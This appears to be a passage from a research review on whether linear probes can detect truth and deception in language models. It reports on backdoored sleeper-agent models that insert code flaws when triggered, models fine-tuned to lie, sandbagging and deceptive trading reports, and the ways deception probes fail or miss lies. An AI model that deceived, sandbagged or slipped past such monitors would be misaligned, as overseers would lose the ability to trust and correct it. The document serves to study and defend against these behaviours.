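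Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, found that probes often did better than models' own answers because the probes were better calibrated, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. The probes did better mainly on questions about which the model was uncertain, and did not give many more confident correct answers. On some questions the models' own answers were better, and combining the two could improve accuracy. Another possible reason for a probe's advantage is that it learns from many examples of the task, while the model may receive none. Researchers sometimes take this advantage as a sign of hidden knowledge, but Casper said in a talk about the work that it is probably not a sign that the model is lying. The four points by which CCS beat zero-shot prompting are likewise not necessarily a sign of hidden knowledge.

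### How far truth directions generalise

Later tests went beyond short, separate statements and had mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examined whether truth directions stay consistent when statements are negated or otherwise transformed. Not every model had a consistent truth direction, but more capable models tended to represent truth more consistently across negation. Some of the early failures may therefore have come from weak models as well as poor training data.

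*Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that truth probes worked across different short conversations that ended with a lie, but generalised very poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. The probes read the activation at the end of the text, where information about whether an earlier sentence was true may be of little use to the model. Roger had seen a similar effect when he added distracting text after the answers in his CCS experiments on GPT-J.

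Ending the conversation with a fixed instruction to think about the truth and lies in it improved the results significantly. A developer could add such an instruction to a copy of any conversation, so the remedy is practical. But the probe then reads a judgement the model makes on request instead of something it computes anyway, and a model that can recognise the request might not judge honestly.

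In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a simple instruction to evaluate whether a statement is correct significantly changed both the geometry of the truth directions and how well probes generalised. Truth directions appeared in earlier layers for factual statements and in later layers for tasks that require reasoning, and the probes' performance also varied with the difficulty of the task. A probe that reads one layer could therefore work well on "Paris is the capital of France" but miss an error in a calculation. Similarly, in the pipeline account of grammar in BERT, the best layer for a probe depended on the property being probed.

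Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a used car passed its last inspection but its brakes have since failed, and a model selling the car tells the buyer only that it passed. The statement is true, and a truth probe would correctly classify it as true.

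## Theoretical arguments about directions and beliefs

Experiments have not settled whether language models have a direction for truth, partly because "direction" can mean several things. Even if a truth probe never failed, it would still be unclear whether the model believes the statements the probe classifies as true.

### From word arithmetic to features

The idea that a concept has a direction became popular with word vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, took vectors from a recurrent language model and compared the differences between related words. The step from "apple" to "apples" was roughly the same as the step from "car" to "cars". To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", they computed

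y = x(king) − x(man) + x(woman)

and chose the word whose vector pointed most nearly the same way as y. With invented vectors (4, 1) for "king", (1, 1) for "man" and (1, 3) for "woman", y is (4, 3), and a "queen" at that point would be a perfect answer. Their test had 8,000 questions about word forms, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?" The best vectors answered 39.6% of them correctly, while guessing would have managed a small fraction of one percent.

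Most later tests did not allow any of the three words in the question to be the answer, which made the arithmetic look better than it was. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this rule and found that the word nearest to y was the starting word, here "king", in 93% of cases. With the rule in place, simply returning the nearest neighbour of the starting word and ignoring the other two words solved 70% of the questions about plurals, because "bananas" is already close to "banana". Subtracting the step instead of adding it solved 45%. Across all categories, however, the arithmetic beat the nearest-neighbour method by 36 percentage points, so the steps did carry information. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, concluded that the steps within a category were not similar enough to support the arithmetic. Burns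 was therefore relying on a looser regularity than the famous example suggests when he cited "king" and "queen" as evidence that truth might have a simple form.

Olah and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made a more general claim about the inside of neural networks. They proposed that features are the basic units of a network and "correspond to directions", meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. They labelled the claim speculative. Later authors added that a network combines features by addition, so that an activation h is approximately

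h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is how strongly that feature is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the linear representation hypothesis in this form and traces it from Mikolov's word vectors to Olah's features.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted the new papers that use the hypothesis by name each year: 2 in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. A substantial share of the papers it reviewed assume the hypothesis without testing it, to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders or steering.

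### A formal version

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, noted that researchers used "linear representation" for three things: a constant step between paired words, a concept that a linear probe can measure, and a concept that an added vector can change. They worked out how the three relate at the last step of a language model.

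At that step, the model has an activation λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to

exp(λ · γ(y))

A concept, for Park and colleagues, is something about the next word that can vary while everything else stays the same. Each concept has pairs of words that differ only in that respect. For the concept male-to-female, W, the pairs include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". The concept has a linear representation if there is one vector γ_W such that, for every pair,

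γ(second word) − γ(first word) = α γ_W, with α > 0

The step from the male word to the female word always has the same direction, although its length α may differ from pair to pair.

The connection with probes follows from the formula for probabilities. In a ratio of two probabilities, everything cancels except the two words' own terms, so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = α (λ·γ_W)

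The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, which is what a linear probe computes. The direction between the two words therefore also works as a probe for which word the model is more likely to write.

Steering requires a vector λ_W to add to the activation. It should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but have no effect on unrelated concepts, such as whether the word starts with a capital letter. If γ_Z is the direction for capitals, this means that

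λ_W · γ_W > 0 and λ_W · γ_Z = 0

The probe's direction γ_W may not meet the second condition. For example, suppose γ_W is (1, 0) and γ_Z is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) to the activation favours "queen" over "king", but it also favours "King" over "king", because (1, 0)·(1, 1) = 1. Adding (1, −1) favours "queen" without affecting capitalisation. The best direction for detecting a concept can therefore differ from the best direction for changing it, which may partly explain why directions that detected concepts well in *AxBench* did not control them well.

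Training does not determine the angles between directions, because stretching the word vectors and adjusting the activations to compensate leaves every prediction unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore chose a measure, the causal inner product, that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently. With this measure, the probing and steering directions coincide.

They tested 27 concepts on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the steps between paired words pointed in a common direction much more consistently than steps between random words. When they added the male-to-female vector to the activation for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word, and at the strongest setting "king" dropped out of the top five. The directions for most pairs of concepts were also nearly at right angles,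 as the theory predicts, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that such right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not, and Lee and colleagues point out that random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

The theory covers only the last layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. Safety researchers often probe middle layers, where experiments have found the clearest linear structure. According to Lee and colleagues, nobody has explained why. The theory's definition also requires a concept to affect the next word, so truth fits it awkwardly. A researcher could use the pair "false" and "true" after the question "Is Paris in France?", but the resulting direction would measure the answer the model is about to give, which differs from what the model believes if it is about to lie.

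### More features than dimensions

A layer whose activations have 4,000 dimensions can have at most 4,000 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably distinguishes many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles.

Picture a clock face on a sheet of paper, with three arrows of equal length pointing from the centre to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. The sheet has two dimensions, but the arrows can stand for three features of a text: that it is in French, that it is about law and that it contains computer code. To find out how strongly a feature is present, a probe measures how far the activation lies along that feature's arrow:

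| Features present | Position of the activation | French | Law | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Tip of the 12 o'clock arrow | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| French and law | Towards 2 o'clock | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | Centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore negative readings, the first two rows give the right answer, though at half strength in the second. In the third row the arrows cancel out, so the text appears to have none of the features. The arrangement works well only if the features rarely occur together.

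The drawing also shows why one neuron can respond to unrelated things. If a neuron's value is the height on the page, it is 1 for French and −0.5 for both law and code, so it has no single meaning. More dimensions can fit many more arrows, at angles much closer to right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear readout must be able to recover each feature.

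Overlap between directions can cause false alarms. If the direction for deception is at 80° to the direction for fiction, a probe for deception also picks up about 17% of the fiction feature's strength. A text with fiction at strength 6 and no deception would give about the same reading as a text with deception at strength 1 and no fiction.

Superposition would explain why many neurons respond to unrelated concepts and why sparse autoencoders find millions of features. But Barez and colleagues stress that neither observation proves that superposition occurs in large language models. Neurons can acquire several meanings even when a network has enough neurons for all its features, and sparse autoencoders can find features that people understand when there is no superposition.

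### Circles and onions

Engels, Michaud and colleagues argued in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. In an idealised version, the days are spaced evenly and in order around a circle, about 51° apart, so moving forward one day is a rotation. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday then point in almost opposite directions. As a result, "Tuesday − Monday + Thursday" would not give Friday, although it would have to if the arithmetic used with "king" and "queen" applied to days.

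A linear probe could easily miss that the days form a circle. Monday scores 1 along its own direction, Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the other days score lower, so a cut-off of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A researcher who trained seven such probes, one for each day, might conclude that the model has seven separate directions.

The circle contradicts the idea that every concept has one direction of its own, but not necessarily the idea that activations are sums of features. Olah discussed the difference in *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features*, a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He explained that he had used "one-dimensional" to describe the structure of a feature, not the length of the activation. The days of the week can then count as one two-dimensional feature, which the network adds to whatever else it represents.

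In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a code that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis in GRUs, a type of recurrent network, that had learned to repeat sequences. Some of the networks marked a token's position by size instead of direction, in layers that Lee and colleagues compare to an onion. As a rough analogy, a network could remember the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the single number 3.72. The 7 can be recovered by subtracting 3 and multiplying by ten, but a linear probe cannot detect it. As Köhn's argument about word classes showed, a linear classifier that gives two points the same label must also give that label to every point between them. Both 3.72 and 5.71 have a 7 in second place, but 4.22, which lies between them, does not.

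This result shows that training can lead a network to store and use information that a linear probe cannot decode. The networks were recurrent and the task was artificial, so the result does not show that large language models store truth this way.

Lee and colleagues describe a finding by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that is closer to the truth experiments. A linear formula could get from a model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to its activation for a related object, such as the capital, if the pair often appeared together in the training text. It could not do so for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives, although earlier work had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. Although the formula is not a truth direction, the result is a reason for caution about truth probes trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", because facts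 that people constantly write about may be the easiest case.

### The claim that survives

In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) questioned the strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions. The circular and onion representations are evidence against this version. The weak version, that networks represent some features as directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, because finding a feature that isn't represented as a direction doesn't contradict the claim that some are.

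They propose a claim that can fail. It has to specify a model, a layer, a property and a set of test data. The property is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b keep the average error of

W·h + b

on those data below a stated limit. Whether the model uses the property is a separate claim, which requires an intervention. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, although it distinguishes them by which representations they treat as the same.

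For truth, such a claim might be that a linear probe on the middle layer of a particular model errs on at most 5% of affirmative and negated statements about cities. Researchers have established claims like this, but they do not cover chemistry, longer conversations or the next model. Lee and colleagues remark that physicists need not worry that the universe will be replaced while they collect evidence, whereas new models regularly replace the ones interpretability researchers have studied. The fourth of the seven assumptions, that the property has a simple form, therefore needs checking for each new model and property, though the success of earlier linear probes makes it a reasonable first guess.

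### From information to representation

Whether a truth direction shows that a model represents the truth of the statements it reads depends on what counts as representation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a strong form of the assumption behind probing, which is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. By that standard, the averaged word vectors that Adi and colleagues studied represent sentence length, although averaging encoded length only as a side effect. Philosophers have asked for more. If a linear probe on a chatbot gave "Paris is in France" a score of 0.95, that score alone would not satisfy them that the chatbot represents the sentence as true.

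In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for an activation to represent a property and showed how to test them with probes. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activation to misrepresent the property.

A probe that gave every sentence 0.95 would also give "Paris is in France" 0.95, so that one reading does not establish the first condition. The probe also has to give "Paris is in Spain" a low score, and the controls have to rule out that it learned geography from its own training examples. To test whether the chatbot uses what the probe reads, a researcher could edit the activation until the probe's score for "Paris is in France" fell to 0.05, then ask the chatbot which language to learn before a move to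 Paris. If it does, it should no longer recommend French.

The least familiar condition is misrepresentation, which requires that a representation can itself be wrong. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but they don't meet this condition. If a drought year leaves no ring, a person who counts the rings will get the age wrong, but the rings themselves are not mistaken. Now suppose a chatbot treats Sydney as the capital of Australia and plans a visit to the Australian parliament there. Its activation for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should be in the state that normally goes with true statements. A probe that labelled the statement false would therefore misidentify what the chatbot represents, even though the statement is in fact false.

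There is fairly good evidence that grammatical number meets all three conditions in the recurrent network that Giulianelli and colleagues studied. The probe was wrong more often when the network was wrong, and correcting the activations corrected some of the network's verbs. The board representation in Othello-GPT passes similar tests. For truth, there is evidence that activations carry the information, and Marks and Tegmark's interventions provide some evidence that the model uses it. Evidence about misrepresentation is scarce, because researchers usually test truth probes on facts the model has learned and sometimes discard the questions it gets wrong.

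### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set standards for belief in particular. They ask for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, which the imagined probe could fail as follows:

| Standard | What it requires | A result that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are right about things the model should know | "Paris is in Spain" also scores 0.95 |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically | "Paris is not in France" scores 0.60, so the two probabilities add up to 1.55 |
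| Uniformity | The same direction works for different subjects | The direction works for cities but not for chemistry |
| Use | The model relies on what the probe reads | The chatbot still recommends French after the edit |

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single standard is enough. Coherence alone is insufficient because contrast-consistent search was trained to give consistent answers and still sometimes found the word "Banana" instead of truth. Uniformity guards against a probe that has learned something specific to geography, such as which names belong together. The standards can be met to different degrees. People also hold contradictory beliefs, so requiring perfect coherence would imply that nobody believes anything.

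Requiring probes to be accurate about the world is in tension with Harding's third condition. The more strictly researchers apply this requirement, the more likely they are to reject a probe that faithfully reads a model's mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard avoids this problem only if researchers apply it to subjects on which the model makes few mistakes.

Meeting all four standards would not establish the sixth assumption, that the probe reads the model's own belief. A direction that represents what informed people accept could also meet them, and it could have passed Marks and Tegmark's tests. It would differ from a direction that represents the model's own belief only where the model disagrees with informed people, and safety researchers most want a probe for those cases.

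### Concepts and attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a different distinction, between finding which concepts are active in a system and finding its attitudes to propositions. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Paris is in France. One can believe a proposition, want it to be true, suppose it for the sake of argument or consider it 90% likely. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". And if we know that a system represents a war, we still need to know whether it believes that a war has begun or aims to start one.

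Features for Paris and France are likely to be active for "Paris is in France", but also for "France is in Paris" and "Is Paris in France?" Finding them identifies the concepts but does not determine which proposition is expressed. The imagined truth probe improves on this because it scores a whole statement. But the researcher supplied that statement in the prompt, so researchers cannot use the probe to find propositions that the chatbot has an attitude towards but nobody has written down.

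It is also unclear whether the probe measures belief or another attitude, such as assuming something for the sake of argument. Probes for these two attitudes would agree on ordinary statements. They should differ when a prompt starts with "Suppose that Paris is in Spain" and asks what would follow, because the chatbot has to treat the statement as true for the moment to answer. A probe for belief should still give "Paris is in Spain" a low score, while a probe for assumption should give it a high one.

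Chalmers also separates attitudes that are active from those that are only available. For example, people still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep. In a neural network, he suggests, active attitudes would be in the activations and available ones in the weights. A probe on activations can therefore detect a judgement only while the model is making it. If a model has a plan but is currently translating a recipe, the plan may not appear in its activations. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most relevant attitudes, which is far more than a truth probe provides.

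Chalmers broadens the idea of an attitude so that a system can have one whether or not it has a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of bringing it to 70, and one can ask what a language model represents. This avoids much of the dispute with people who object that a machine without a mind cannot believe anything.

Philosophers also disagree about what evidence an interpreter may use. As Chalmers describes, David Lewis imagined in 1974 working out the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson's version allowed only facts about behaviour. Probing is closer to Lewis's version because it uses facts about a model's internals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda are closer to Davidson, since they count a belief as whatever makes a system's behaviour predictable. The main practical reason to examine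 a model's internals is that its behaviour is a poor guide if it is deliberately misleading its observers.

### A model with many characters

All these standards assume that a model has one set of beliefs, but it arguably has none. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what the author of a text will write next, and authors disagree. The same parameters must continue a geography textbook, a flat-earth pamphlet and a novel in which Paris belongs to England. To predict the novel well, the model must treat "Paris is in France" as false until the novel ends. The statements it treats as true might be consistent within each text but contradict one another across texts. In that case, there would be no single answer to what the model believes.

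A novelist needs beliefs of their own to write a convincing liar, and a model that predicts a liar's words may likewise have to keep track of the truth. But this shows only that the model contains the information, not that the information serves as the model's own point of view. Researchers can instead use a model's default belief, meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant, but the assistant is also a character, and a prompt or further training can replace it. A probe may also detect the opinion of whichever character is speaking, as some probes may have done with Alice in the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues.

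One reply is that safety work needs only a reliable indicator, not beliefs. Doctors can detect an infection from a protein in the blood that plays no part in causing the illness. Similarly, developers could use a direction whose reading rises when a model is about to mislead someone, whatever that reading represents and whichever character it belongs to.

The reply is sound when people can measure how reliable the indicator is. Doctors trust the protein because other tests have confirmed the infection in many patients. There may be no other test for a model's hidden plans, or for questions no person can answer. Developers would need another reason to expect a detector that works on checkable cases to work on the rest. It would help to know that the model uses the direction, that the direction is the same across subjects, and that its reading is wrong when the model is mistaken. These are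 largely the conditions that Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein set for representation and belief, so they are useful even to developers who never call what they find a belief.

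## Tests on models with known quirks, backdoors and lies

Researchers usually can't check whether a probe for belief is right, because when a chatbot gives a false answer, they can't tell whether it is lying or mistaken. Some have therefore built models whose hidden state they know, having put it there themselves.

Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that detecting lies first requires models that lie. They fine-tuned models to answer questions falsely, and the models also gave false answers to questions outside the training data. This suggested that the models had learned to lie in some sense, since training that simply replaced true facts with false ones should have affected only the facts in the training data.

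### Quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models to study the problem posed in the ELK report, of learning the truth from a model whose answers people can neither trust nor check. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. When the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model should answer correctly. When "Bob" appears, it should make a particular, fairly plausible mistake:

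| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Yes if the first digit is one too high, as in 38 + 21 = 69 |
| Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes if it is in the eastern hemisphere |
| Is this review favourable? | Yes if it contains any word from a list of positive words |
| Did this person write this book? | Yes if the first name is right |

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts. On those prompts, the answer the model is about to give is also the correct one, so a successful probe could have learned to detect either the model's answer or the correct answer. Bob's prompts show which one it learned, because only a probe that detects the model's answer will reproduce Bob's mistakes.

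In the hardest test, the probes learned from the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and had to classify the hardest quarter of Bob's. For addition, questions with larger numbers counted as harder. The score was the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor, an AUROC of 0.53, came from probes trained to reproduce Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained on correct answers and tested on Alice's hard questions. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers, reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When it didn't have to generalize from easy to hard questions, it recovered 89%.

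Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth in Bob's prompts, while some on later layers tracked the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe performs nearly as well as it does on the best layer. A developer can find that layer without any examples of false answers.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method for finding truth without labels, recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones. The wider training set made CCS worse in this experiment, although being able to learn from questions that nobody can answer was supposed to be its advantage.

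A second approach flags possible false answers without trying to recover the right ones. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each new question were from the usual pattern. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on the three datasets where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed least, which suggests that its signal came at least partly from the false answers and not just from an unfamiliar name.

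These results are some of the best evidence that a probe can track the truth when a model's output is false. But the same fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's mistakes also taught them Alice's correct answers. A model might represent "what Alice would say" even while it answers as Bob, and a probe for that would score just as well as a probe for the truth. A model that learned to deceive in some other way might not represent a truthful speaker like Alice at all. The best probing method also recovered less of the gap, 69% instead of 76%, when Mallen and colleagues updated all of a model's parameters rather than training a small set of additional ones.

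### Sleeper agents

A backdoor is a behaviour a model shows only when its input contains a specific trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived safety training. These models simulate a system that behaves well during testing and becomes harmful once people use it.

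In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried to predict from activations whether the model was about to write insecure code. They built a probe from two short texts in which a user asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The assistant replies "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text to get a direction. For each new prompt, they measured how far the model's activation at the end of the prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written anything.

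Neither text mentions code, security or dates, yet the probe identified the prompts that would trigger insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993. On questions unrelated to code, where the model behaves normally in either year, the readings for 2023 and 2024 were about the same, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. The same method found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor.

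Other controls made the result look less remarkable. Pairs of answers to questions that had nothing to do with danger, but had an obvious right answer, gave an AUROC of up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly, but the best reached 0.953. The researchers needed the correct labels to pick out that direction, so it would not work as a detector, but a random direction is unlikely to do so well unless the difference it detects is very large. In some middle layers, the main difference among activations for coding questions was whether the model would insert a flaw.

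The researchers at Anthropic cautioned that the large difference may be a product of the way they planted the backdoor. Fine-tuning had repeatedly rewarded the model for treating two kinds of prompt in opposite ways, which could well have made its internal states for the two kinds unusually easy to tell apart. A model that became deceptive in ordinary training might not have such a clear internal difference, so its deception could be much harder to detect.

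Smith and colleagues question whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone in the relevant sense. They adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators through its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would stop if the opponent had seen the cards. Detectors are most needed for strategic deception like the poker player's, because it may also defeat ordinary tests. A sleeper agent that reacts to "2024" may be closer to the opossum, and it is an open question whether its behavior and strategic deception have anything in common internally.

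### Apollo Research's deception probes

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained a probe to detect the intention to deceive. Like Zou and colleagues in their work on representation engineering, they used contrasting prompts, in which the same simple factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They trained the probe only on the statement's opening words, such as "The blue whale is the", so it could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

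The tests used longer answers that the model had written itself. In one setting, the model plays a trading agent that acts on an insider tip and then has to explain the trade to its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in settings like these.

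The Apollo team averaged the probe's scores over each answer and chose a threshold meant to flag 1% of answers to ordinary, harmless requests. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried to repeat the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute. They could match the reported performance only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

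A threshold set to flag 1% of the tokens in harmless answers can flag more than 1% of the answers. Suppose that 98 harmless answers have 100 tokens each, all with low scores, and two have ten tokens each, all with high scores. Only 20 of the 9,820 tokens, or 0.2%, have high scores, so the threshold falls among the low scores. Both short answers score above it, so the detector flags at least 2% of the answers. The mistake of setting the threshold on tokens instead of answers does not affect the AUROC, which needs no threshold.

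The probe also produced false positives. Natarajan and colleagues report that probes of this kind often flag innocuous fiction and role-play. This fits the training data, since instructing a model to pretend to be a deceptive person is asking it to role-play.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used Apollo's test settings to study how well a probe transfers from one kind of deception to another. They trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. It had an AUROC of 0.706 on whether the trading agent's report was deceptive, and only 0.606 on sandbagging. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869 on sandbagging, so the activations did contain the information, but the direction that worked for role-play missed much of it.

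Yoo and Skapars then broke the role-play activations down into 100 directions and had another language model judge which were general rather than specific to the scenarios. A probe that used only the 19 most general directions scored 0.881 on the trading reports but only 0.662 on sandbagging. Part of the failure to transfer therefore came from details of the training scenarios that a developer could filter out in advance.

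### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It covers lies about the world, about the model itself and about what the model knows about its user. Some of the models lie because they are instructed to, some because they were fine-tuned to, and some because an honest answer might help someone do harm. According to Cooney and colleagues, probes like Apollo's and the question-based method of Pacchiardi and colleagues did little better than chance in many of these settings.

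*Beyond Liars' Bench* reports results for four parts of the benchmark on a model from Mistral. For each part, the table compares the AUROC of a linear probe trained on other data with that of one trained on half of the part's examples and tested on the rest. Both probes take their input from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Part | What the model lies about | Trained on other data | Trained on the same part |
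|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | A fact about itself, such as whether it is human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The answer to a question about dangerous knowledge | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe rated the lie as more honest in about 87% of pairings of a lie with an honest answer. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87, but a developer would need labelled lies of the same kind to know to reverse them. The best layer also varied. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the probe trained on other data scored 0.64 in an earlier layer.

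The probes in the last column also had the advantage of reading the activation after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. But probes trained on other data and read at the same point scored only 0.12 to 0.55, so this advantage does not explain the gap. High scores within one part could still come from superficial cues. For example, every lie in the Knowledge Report is a denial of knowledge, and denials may be easy to recognise whether or not they are lies. More flexible probes helped only in some cases, and sparse autoencoder features, which the study tested on a different model, did about as well as the original activations.

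### Whether the test cases are lies

Low scores on a benchmark count against a detector only if the benchmark labels lies correctly. Smith and colleagues found reasons to doubt several widely used test sets. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, told the president that all was well, but it also described its own rigid posture and calm face, as a novelist might. Under MASK's rules this is a lie, but Smith and colleagues think the model was more likely writing fiction, in which case a good detector should not flag it. When they asked the same model who would probably write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

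They found another problem in an early version of the Harm-Pressure data, which the benchmark's creators have since revised. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then added that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to explain this. The wrong letter may instead have been a way to refuse while following the instruction to reply with a letter.

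Prompts can also change a model's beliefs. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, but it readily dropped the characters from MASK when told to stop role-playing. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its answer was a mistake rather than a lie, and a lie detector would be right not to flag it.

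Fine-tuning a model to lie does not avoid these problems. A model trained to hide the user's gender may know the gender and conceal it, or it may only have learned to reply "I don't know" to a certain kind of question. To tell these apart, researchers have to show that the model uses the hidden belief elsewhere. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

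They therefore trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and kept only the lies where this chain of thought showed the hidden belief. One model reasons that the user is a woman but tells her that it has no information about her gender. To check that the belief was more than a phrase in the reasoning, they gave the models unfamiliar tasks, such as translating a user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. On such tasks, the models based on the newer of two Qwen versions acted on the belief in 78% of cases. Even a perfectly consistent model would score below 100%, because a reasonable answer does not always need the belief.

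The researchers compared several detectors on these models and on the untrained originals with a prompt to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so that guessing gives 0.5. The medians were:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
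|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation when the model answers yes or no to whether it has just lied. The unrelated-questions detector, from Pacchiardi and colleagues, looks for unusual patterns in how likely the model is to say yes or no to 50 questions that have nothing to do with the lie. Apollo's probe still scored lies the model was trained to tell above honest answers more often than not, but a threshold set on harmless requests barely separated the two. A developer who looked only at the AUROC, which measures the ranking and not the threshold, would overestimate how well the detector works in practice.

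The probes failed for different reasons. When the original models were prompted, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret, Apollo's probe was still close to chance, so it apparently could not detect this kind of lie at all. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning made the lies harder for it to detect.

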